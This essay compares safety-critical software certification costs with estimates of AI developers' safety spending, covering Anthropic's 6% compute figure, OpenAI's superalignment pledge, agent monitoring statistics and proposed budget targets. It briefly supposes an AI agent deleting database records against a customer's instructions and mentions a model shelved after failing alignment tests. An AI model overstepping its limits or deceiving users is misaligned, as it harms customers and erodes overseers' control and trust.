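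Computers have also become much cheaper. A million simulated copies could run for a billion hours between them in about six weeks. At an assumed one cent per copy per hour, that would cost $10 million, which many aircraft programmes could afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible, but they object that the simulator, and whatever judges the answers, may be wrong.

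Even a small doubt about the simulator's realism is enough to undermine the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a real condition that would make the software fail once in a million hours. That chance alone adds an expected failure rate of one in 100 million hours, ten times the target, however long the simulation runs. Paying for more simulated hours can't make it certain that they resemble real flight. MCAS would probably have passed tests in a simulator built on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

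### Other evidence of a low failure rate

Testing is not the only reason to trust a program, and three other kinds of evidence fill part of the gap.

#### A careful process

DO-178C sets objectives for correctness, while the safety target is a failure rate, and it isn't obvious how more of one gives less of the other. Rushby offers an explanation, developed from work by Littlewood, Strigini and a colleague. A careful process makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If it has none, it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. The chance of failure is then at most

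(chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that it fails if imperfect)

A nuclear shutdown system might have a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. If the regulator assumes the software is imperfect, tests must show that it meets the full target. But if a good process gives 90% confidence that the software is perfect, tests only need to show at most one failure in 100 demands, which takes about a tenth as many tests.

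Aviation, by contrast, relies almost entirely on the process. Rushby doubts that the process is good enough for that. From several incidents in which software was at fault, Rushby guesses that recent aircraft software fails about once every 10 million hours, or more often. Aircraft makers also test the complete aircraft heavily, although DO-178B gives them no credit for it. If those tests reduce the risk a thousandfold, the process leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software is imperfect. These are rough guesses, and they include incidents that killed nobody. Still, they suggest that Level A makes software much safer but misses the official target by a factor of 100.

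A company's past successes can't confirm that its method has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%. To reach 99.99%, a company would need about 10,000 successful projects, all similar to the new one.

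#### Redundancy

Another approach is to have several teams write separate versions of the same program and use the answer that most versions give. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and each give a wrong answer once in a million runs, or about once every 280 hours. If their errors are independent, two of them would be wrong on the same run only about once in 100 million hours.

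Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Without the assumption of independence, the three voting versions could fail together anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours.

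Littlewood and Strigini accept that separate versions of a program improve reliability, but less than they would if the versions failed independently. A company that pays for a second or third version gets a real benefit but can't easily measure it. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions fail independently and expect a joint failure only once in 10 billion hours.

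#### Service history

The most convincing evidence comes from software in use. Littlewood and Strigini cite the American Bell system's telephone switches, which ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take 333 years to accumulate a billion hours, and ten thousand would take 33 years. A large fleet can therefore show that software is very reliable, but rarely that it meets the target.

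This evidence also comes only after passengers have taken the risk, and it weakens with each change to the software. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes, and only more running time can show that it hasn't. Some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all these kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but nothing close to one failure in a billion hours. They suggest designing the rest of the system so that nobody's life depends on such a claim. A 1991 draft of British guidance for nuclear plants took this approach. Designers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. Money spent on a simple backup may therefore buy more safety than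 the same money spent on perfecting the main program.

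## How much do AI developers spend on safety now?

No frontier developer seems to have published a total for its safety spending. The closest figure is a percentage from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that covers only computing power in one week of July 2026. For the other companies, there are lists of team names, publication counts, and a pledge that OpenAI made in 2023 and reportedly didn't keep.

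### What counts as safety spending

An AI developer's safety spending falls into four categories: alignment research, evaluation, safeguards, and security and governance. Security and governance includes protecting a model's files from theft, reviewing risky decisions and reporting incidents. Spending in all four categories also helps the company sell its product.

| Kind of spending | What the money buys | How the same work helps sales |
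|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researchers' pay, computing power for experiments | The model does what customers ask |
| Evaluation | Writing and running tests, working with outside testers | The company finds faults before customers do |
| Running safeguards | Computing power for filters and monitors, staff to review flagged cases | Business customers trust the service |
| Security and governance | Protection against theft, review boards, incident reports | Trade secrets stay secret, and lawsuits are less likely |

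Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to tidy a database without deleting any records, and the agent deletes some anyway. Training the model to follow instructions would make it easier to sell, and also safer, because an agent that ignores limits could do serious harm in other settings. An accountant could reasonably count all, half or none of the cost of that training as safety spending.

The same problem arises for anyone who wants to limit AI progress by limiting the computing power, or compute, that companies use to make models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little, because companies could relabel their projects to escape a limit. A company reporting its safety budget is similarly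 tempted to label too much work as safety. If it followed Westover and Sheffield's strict approach and left out everything doubtful, its figure would be a minimum, while a generous definition could produce a much larger figure from the same accounts.

### Where a developer's money goes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has broken down 2025 spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

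| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures are more reliable because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections. Epoch AI calculated the total by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion, and worked out the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin.

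Compute makes up 57 to 70% of the budget at all three companies, while the cost of certified software is mostly labor. An AI developer's safety spending can therefore look very different when measured as a share of staff time than as a share of compute.

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just three months, July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

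*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%. Those figures imply running costs of about $15 billion, of which compute made up roughly two-thirds, close to its share in 2025.

The company's reported loss is a much worse basis for a safety percentage. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter and attributes most of it to computing costs. Computing can't account for most of the loss if revenue was about $17 billion and compute cost $10 billion. Mowshowitz explains an earlier $80 billion loss as an accounting effect: Anthropic owed investors notes that would turn into shares, and it had to revalue them upward as its share price rose. The same effect probably explains most of the third-quarter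 loss.

#### Anthropic's share offering

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That duty doesn't require a minimum safety budget. American accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety either, and a company can spread the cost across research, customer service and administration.

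Mowshowitz read the filing closely and listed ten main takeaways. None is a figure for safety spending, which suggests that the filing doesn't contain a prominent one. He also complains that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to investors. If so, the filing might understate the company's commitment to safety, just as a page written for safety researchers might overstate it.

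### Six per cent of research compute

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It presents three measurements that outsiders could use to follow such an effort: how much AI research AI itself does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

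Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. It used about 12% for AI-driven research and development. The two categories may overlap, because AI agents can also do safety research.

There are some reasons to trust the 6% figure. It is unflattering for a company with Anthropic's reputation, so Anthropic had little to gain by inventing it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers compute one of the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify. The company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it and monitor these figures.

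One week is a short sample. The safety share would have been unusually low if Anthropic was training a large model that week, and higher if it was between training runs. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% doesn't directly measure its total safety effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, a researcher who spends a month thinking about how a model might deceive its users costs a lot in salary but uses almost no compute.

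#### What the 6% is worth in dollars

The 6% for safety applies only to research compute, which was part of the $10 billion. Research took 60% of all compute in 2025, but may have taken less in 2026 because Anthropic had many more customers to serve. If it took between a third and 60%, research compute cost $3.3 to $6 billion in the quarter, and 6% of that was $200 to $360 million.

This would be 1.3 to 2.4% of Anthropic's running costs for the quarter, but the top of the range is nearly as much as the company spent on all its computing in 2023. A safety budget can grow very fast in dollars and still be a small percentage of running costs.

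A figure like this would be hard to audit if companies had something to lose from reporting it honestly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log the purpose and chip-hours of every computing job and publish the totals. They warn that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share, which was at most 3.6% of all compute on the assumptions above.

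#### The cost of running safeguards

Research compute presumably excludes the filters and monitors that run whenever customers or employees use a model, and these can be expensive. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screened requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons, and found that the filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic later reported that a new design added only about 1%. Spending on safeguards can therefore fall without making them less effective.

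Monitoring AI agents is another growing expense. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system, which checks finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most serious. A small team could review 50 transcripts a week, so most of the cost must come from the automated checks.

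OpenAI's monitoring may be more expensive per action. The company told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it checks its internal coding agents with one of its most capable types of model, at its highest reasoning setting. The monitor reads each conversation in full, so the cost rises as the agents do more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

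### How many people work on safety?

The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. Its summer edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which measures spending or the number of safety staff. But the institute also asked the companies, in a questionnaire, for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety research team.

| Company | Answer |
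|---|---|
| Z.ai | "10+", working on immediate product safety |
| OpenAI | Names of two leaders and several groups, no numbers |
| Anthropic | Names of several teams, no numbers |
| Meta | Names of teams, no numbers |
| Google DeepMind | No number |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Did not return the questionnaire |

Z.ai, the only company that gave a number, also has public accounts. If ten people each cost $200,000 a year, the team costs $2 million. Z.ai's expenses in the first half of 2025 were equivalent to $624 million a year, so the team's pay would be about 0.3% of total expenses, or 1.4% of staff costs. The true figure is probably higher, because "10+" is a minimum and the estimate leaves out compute. Still, the team would have to be more than thirty times as large for its pay to reach 10% of the company's expenses.

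The institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. This finding would be stronger if xAI had answered the questionnaire, but a developer with a large safety team would have good reason to mention it somewhere.

One of the few figures for OpenAI's safety staffing comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there. He told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had reduced the group working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI from about 30 people to about 16. The figure is old, comes from a critic, and excludes staff who worked on the safety of current products. By 2026 OpenAI listed groups for dangerous-capability evaluations, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), oversight and several other subjects, but the list doesn't show whether they include tens or hundreds of people.

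The index's grades are a poor substitute for staff numbers. Anthropic's C+, the highest grade, reflects published policies, test results and support for outside research, as well as what its teams do. A company could raise its grade at almost no cost by publishing documents it already had.

### Counting publications

Another way to estimate a company's priorities is to count what it publishes. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of publications about safety had changed over time.

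Anthropic's share had clearly fallen, OpenAI's had risen, and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mainly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. OpenAI's 59 posts are spread over ten years, about six a year, so a couple of extra safety posts could noticeably change the curve. It is also hard to classify months of work from a title. In a second version of the article, Finke added that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and described the study as an accurate measurement with a doubtful connection to the thing of interest.

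Readers of that version pointed out larger problems:

- Finke's program missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which makes Anthropic's safety share look too small.
- Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its main AI models, which makes its safety share look too small as well.
- All three companies keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret, which makes every safety share look too large.

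The third problem is probably the most serious. A company could double its work on capabilities without publishing any of it, and its apparent commitment to safety wouldn't change. Anthropic's decline might likewise mean only that it had started writing more about its products, as Finke acknowledges. One reader who raised the issue thought nobody could answer the question from public data. Finke suggested using research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by the number of authors, which would help with the differences in size between publications but not with unpublished work.

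### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known safety budget in the industry was one that OpenAI promised in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to working out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new "superalignment" team set up to do this.

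Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received the promised share. OpenAI had refused several requests from the team's leaders for more chips, although the team's use was never close to 20%. The company also had not made clear whether it would provide the 20% in equal yearly parts or mostly towards the end.

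OpenAI most likely fell well short in the first ten months. Most of this evidence is anonymous, and people who leave a dissolved team may well be bitter, but Leike's public complaint supports it, and OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the team's usage. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have caught up in the rest of the four years.

The wording of the pledge also made it smaller than it sounded. Twenty per cent of the compute "secured to date" is a fixed amount, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has tripled every year. At that rate, spending would be 27 times as high after three years. The whole pledge, if OpenAI delivered it in a single year, would be about 0.7% of spending in 2026. Spread evenly over four years, it would be less than 0.2%. (The calculation treats compute secured in 2023 as one year's spending. If OpenAI had already signed contracts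 for several years, the pledge was worth more.)

Anthropic's 6% is a share of current research compute, so it could easily be more computing than OpenAI's 20% of a fixed amount would have been. A company that makes a promise like OpenAI's can keep it while safety's share of the budget shrinks every year.

### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Some safety work happens outside the developers. The largest published sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that the foundation had initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and to technical solutions to "AI resilience". The foundation was to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year of March 2026, partly in independent testing, industry standards and safety research. OpenAI didn't say how the foundation would divide the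 money, so the safety portion is unknown.

The budgets of the evaluators themselves are much smaller, although the figures below are a few years old and some have probably grown.

| Organisation | Funding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million, about $125 million | Initial funding, 2023 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 |
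| METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models | About $17 million | Donations announced in 2024 |

These sums add up to about $150 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $110 million a day on compute, so it would have spent $150 million in about a day and a half.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since an evaluator doesn't have to train a frontier model to test one. Developers also provide access that would otherwise cost money. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers could send more requests than ordinary paying users, up to a limit. This access doesn't appear in the evaluators' budgets, and it may not appear in the developers' safety budgets either.

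Independent checking on NASA projects costs roughly 3 to 18% as much as the software work. Even 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026 would give outside evaluators $500 million for the year.

Evaluators that rely on donations and public money, rather than fees from the companies they test, have less reason to be lenient than the Common Criteria laboratories, whose customers choose and pay them. But they still need access to the companies' models, which the companies can refuse.

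### The cost of waiting

Safety can also cost a company sales. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited up to six weeks longer for a new flagship.

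OpenAI hasn't said what the decision cost, but a hypothetical case suggests the scale. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If a six-week delay reduced its sales by 5% over those weeks, it would lose about $390 million, more than Anthropic's estimated spending on safety compute for the whole quarter. The 5% is a guess, and the loss could be far lower if customers kept using the older model, or higher if they moved to a competitor.

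Not all of the lost revenue is a cost of safety. A model that deceives its users would also have annoyed customers and led to lawsuits, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons. Some of the work on the shelved model presumably helped with the next one. But a budget that counted only the alignment tests would leave out the cost of shelving the model, which was the largest cost the tests led to.

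Companies also give up income in other ways. The *AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing unrestricted military use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic didn't choose that delay, so it is little evidence of the company's priorities, though it would have affected customers and shareholders in the same way as a voluntary one.

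Developers seem less willing to accept long delays. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their danger limits. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This is understandable when rivals are a few weeks behind, but it means a company could increase its safety budget every year and still release a model it had doubts about.

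### A range for Anthropic

No single percentage for the whole industry is defensible, but we can estimate a rough range for Anthropic from its 2025 cost structure and the 6% figure. The other two safety shares in the table are guesses, chosen to make the range wide.

| Part of the budget | Share of all costs | Safety share, low case | Safety share, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 6% | 6% |
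| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 1% | 10% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| **Safety as a share of all costs** | | **4.3%** | **12.8%** |

On these assumptions, Anthropic spends between 4 and 13% of its budget on safety. Only 2.5 percentage points of that come from a number the company has published. Most of the uncertainty is in the safety share of staff and other costs, since raising it from 5 to 25% adds six percentage points to the total. A headcount for each safety team, which the Future of Life Institute asked for and didn't get, would narrow the range more than another week of compute data.

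The range excludes lost sales, and it would be higher if Anthropic counted ordinary training in following instructions as safety. There is no published percentage on which to base an estimate for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They may well spend a smaller share on safety than Anthropic does, but the evidence is mostly reputation. Z.ai's share could be below 1%.

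## What budgets would certification figures imply for an AI developer?

Suppose Anthropic had set its 2025 safety budget by copying a certified industry. NASA spent 3.2% of its Shuttle flight software budget on independent checkers, and 3.2% of what Anthropic spent on training models is about $130 million. Avionics companies told Borde that rework, validation and verification made up 70% of their software development costs, and 70% of everything Anthropic spent is about $6.8 billion, or 52 times as much. The two percentages differ by a factor of 22, and the spending totals they apply to differ by a factor of 2.4.

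Neither calculation respects what the original figure measured. Some of the other possible conversions do better.

### Choosing the spending base

Compute accounts for most of an AI developer's costs, so a safety percentage means little unless the reader knows which total it is a percentage of. There are at least four possible totals.

The smallest is the final training run, which produces the model that the company releases. People who quote the cost of training a frontier model often mean only this. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's, with wide margins of error. The rest went on experiments, data generation and unreleased models. If Anthropic's share was 10%, its final runs cost about $410 million in 2025, and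 the Shuttle percentage would give a safety budget of $13 million. The final run is a poor base for this calculation because it leaves out most of the cost of developing the model.

An AI developer's total expenses are the largest figure to use, and they include much that is unrelated to development, such as the computing used to serve customers. An aircraft maker doesn't count the airline's fuel when calculating the share of its software budget spent on testing.

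That leaves research compute alone, or research compute plus researchers' pay. The combined total is the closest match to a software development budget. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 research compute at $4.1 billion, and its staff and other costs at $2.9 billion. If half of the $2.9 billion went to research and development, the combined total is about $5.6 billion.

| Percentage applied | Research compute, $4.1 billion | Research compute and staff, $5.6 billion | All expenses, $9.7 billion |
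|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (Shuttle checkers) | $130 million | $180 million | $310 million |
| 10–18% (IV&V on a new project) | $410–740 million | $560 million–$1.0 billion | $1.0–1.7 billion |
| 50–70% (verification, assurance and rework in avionics) | $2.1–2.9 billion | $2.8–3.9 billion | $4.9–6.8 billion |

The most defensible conversion applies the IV&V figure of 10–18% to research compute and staff. That figure was measured against development cost, and IV&V has a recognisable counterpart at an AI developer, a separate team that tests what others have built. The figure covers only independent checking, so the developers' own tests would need additional budget.

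Even this figure needs adjusting, because IV&V spending is almost all on labour. If independent evaluators use as much compute per person as the researchers who build the models, $560 million to $1.0 billion is about right. If they use hardly any compute, the percentage should apply only to spending on research staff, and the budget falls to roughly $150–260 million.

The Shuttle's 3.2% is too low for a new model, because it paid only for checking changes to existing software.

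By contrast, the avionics percentage covers too much, because it includes ordinary debugging. Companies that make uncertified software spend about as large a share of their budgets on that. Much of an AI developer's research is similar work, such as diagnosing failed training runs and checking whether a new model beats the old one. A company that counted all of it might already spend 50% of its research budget on "verification" without having run any safety tests.

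### The same conversion in 2026

Anthropic's costs have grown so much that the 2025 budgets are out of date. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based on the company's amended share-offering documents, gives $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. That matches the sum of $8.945 billion for the first half, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion imply total costs of about $34.5 billion.

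Sacra doesn't split spending between research and serving customers. The table assumes that research and development took half of compute spending and half of other spending, excluding about $2 billion that Anthropic spent on matching donations.

| Percentage applied | Research compute, $9.4 billion | Research compute and staff, $16 billion | All expenses, $34.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | $300 million | $510 million | $1.1 billion |
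| 10–18% | $0.9–1.7 billion | $1.6–2.9 billion | $3.5–6.2 billion |
| 50–70% | $4.7–6.6 billion | $8–11 billion | $17–24 billion |

The largest budget is now 80 times the smallest, because research compute is a smaller share of total expenses than it was in 2025. Total expenses are a poor base for a safety budget because they include charitable donations. Under a 70% rule, $2 billion in donations would require Anthropic to spend another $1.4 billion on safety.

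Any fixed percentage ties safety spending to a company's finances instead of its risks. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion. The same percentage of all expenses would have given OpenAI a safety budget 3.5 times as large as Anthropic's that year, though its models were probably not 3.5 times as dangerous.

### What a cost multiplier implies

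A cost multiplier of *m* adds (*m* − 1) times the existing cost to the budget. The table takes three multipliers for the most critical software and applies them to Anthropic's 2025 costs.

| Multiplier | Compared with | Extra cost, research staff only | Extra cost, staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.7 (Hilderman) | Good commercial software | $1.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2.3 (Solcept) | Structured development | $1.9 billion | $7.3 billion |
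| 7 (Solcept) | Normal product development | $8.7 billion | $34 billion |

Certification multiplies the hours that engineers spend on requirements, tests and records. It doesn't require repeating the model's training, so it makes more sense to apply the multiplier to staff costs than to compute. Choosing a multiplier is harder. AI developers review code and track versions, which suggests one of the lower multipliers, but none of them specifies a model's behaviour in line-by-line requirements, which suggests a higher one.

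Under the lower two multipliers, Anthropic would have added $1.0 to 1.9 billion, or 10 to 20%, to its 2025 expenses. This estimate is looser than the one from IV&V because it relies on consultants' rules of thumb. It also assumes that engineers already know how to produce the evidence and only need to be paid to do it.

### A third of the research budget

The best-known spending target, which didn't come from certification, is at least a third of AI research and development budgets. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend that share on safety and ethical use. It cites the size of the possible harm and how little work was under way, with only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications on safety. It also argues that more computing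 power won't solve problems such as overseeing very capable models.

These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show that the share should be a third. The paper describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if the other two-thirds goes to capabilities, safety gets only half as much. The two amounts are comparable only if a good part of the budget goes to neither. The target is probably best read as a round number that expresses a priority.

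The paper cites aviation, medical devices and defence software as safety-critical industries where companies make safety cases, and argues that AI developers should likewise carry the burden of proof. It does not suggest that AI companies should spend a third of their budgets on safety because aircraft makers do.

For Anthropic, a third of research and development would have been about $1.9 billion in 2025 and $5.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly two to three times the allowance based on IV&V. The paper's list of work is also much broader than independent checking, and includes research on robustness, on what happens inside models, on bias, and on defences against other people's misuse of AI.

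### Nuclear plants and compute caps

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its percentage on the nuclear industry. It reports that nuclear plants often spend at least 20–30% of their capital costs on safety, and it uses the midpoint of that range. ECI is Epoch AI's index of model capability.

The 205-point trigger comes from comparing the damage caused by Chernobyl with that caused by the worst AI attack so far, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The post puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3 to 6 billion for the theft. The strongest public model at the time of the theft scored 169. If the danger doubles every 5 points, as the post assumes, another 36 points would mean 7.2 doublings, or about 150 times the damage. That would be $440 to 880 billion, a range that includes the estimate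 for Chernobyl.

ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate, and says 25% is "obviously, not enough". The aim is a specific commitment that companies might accept, which could prepare the ground for stronger ones. The nuclear figure is still a weak basis for it. Much of what makes a reactor safe is concrete, steel and spare pumps, which are closer to a model's safeguards than to research or testing.

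Other proposals would limit capabilities research directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes tentative ideas for American regulation. A week before it came out, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Dean and Larsen, also at the AI Futures Project, later gave an example of how a company might move its compute.

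In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%. Other research, mainly safety work, rises from 4% to 11%, as do filters against misuse. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%.

How much the safety percentage changes depends greatly on the base. As a share of all research compute, non-capabilities work rises from 6% (coincidentally the figure EconoTimes reported for Anthropic) to 37%, but the compute it uses grows less than threefold. Most of the increase in the share comes from cutting total research compute, so a company could meet the one-third target without tripling its safety work.

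The table puts the targets on one footing, using the estimates for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026.

| Basis for the budget | Share | Of what | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV&V on a new project | 10–18% | Research and development | $1.6–2.9 billion |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 22%, half of it for safeguards | All compute | $4.1 billion |
| ptd | 25% | All compute | $4.7 billion |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least 33% | Research and development | At least $5.3 billion |

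The last three amounts are close, but they don't confirm one another. Dean and Larsen's numbers illustrate a way to slow AI development, ptd's are based on reactors, and Bengio and colleagues gave no calculation for theirs. No legislature appears to have set a minimum percentage.

### Economic models of safety spending

An economist would start from what the safety is worth. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does this for society as a whole. (This is the Stanford economist, not the software consultant Capers Jones.)

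US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. How much of that to spend depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of national income, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending is *η*, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP.

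The full model gives a much larger answer. Its main case has a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which by Jones's formula lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In the model, a reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth this much because everyone's lives are at stake.

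When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the amount worth spending averaged more than 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most cases. Jones gives future generations no value in any of these results. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about government policy in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and that basing policy on the far future would demand too much of people alive today.

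The model's weak point is its assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk. Jones let the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate vary from 0 to 99%, because nobody knows the true figure. If it were below about 15% in the main case, optimal spending in the model would be zero. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, says the model's inputs are hugely uncertain, but praises it as simple and transparent and warns against abandoning important problems for lack of data.

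The results also can't be turned into a share of a company's budget. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, six times Anthropic's total costs at their 2026 rate. The money could go to governments, universities and other organisations as well as developers. Jones's model supports the view that society spends too little on safety, which is a reason to doubt any benchmark that would leave spending near its current level.

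#### Who gives up the compute

Percentage targets for safety spending usually leave out where the extra money should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute for safety research from customers makes their service worse now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

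Which source of compute sacrifices less value depends on how much customers stand to gain once the most capable models arrive. If they stand to gain a great deal, delaying those models loses a lot of value, so the compute should come from customers. If the gain is below a certain threshold, it should come from capabilities research as well.

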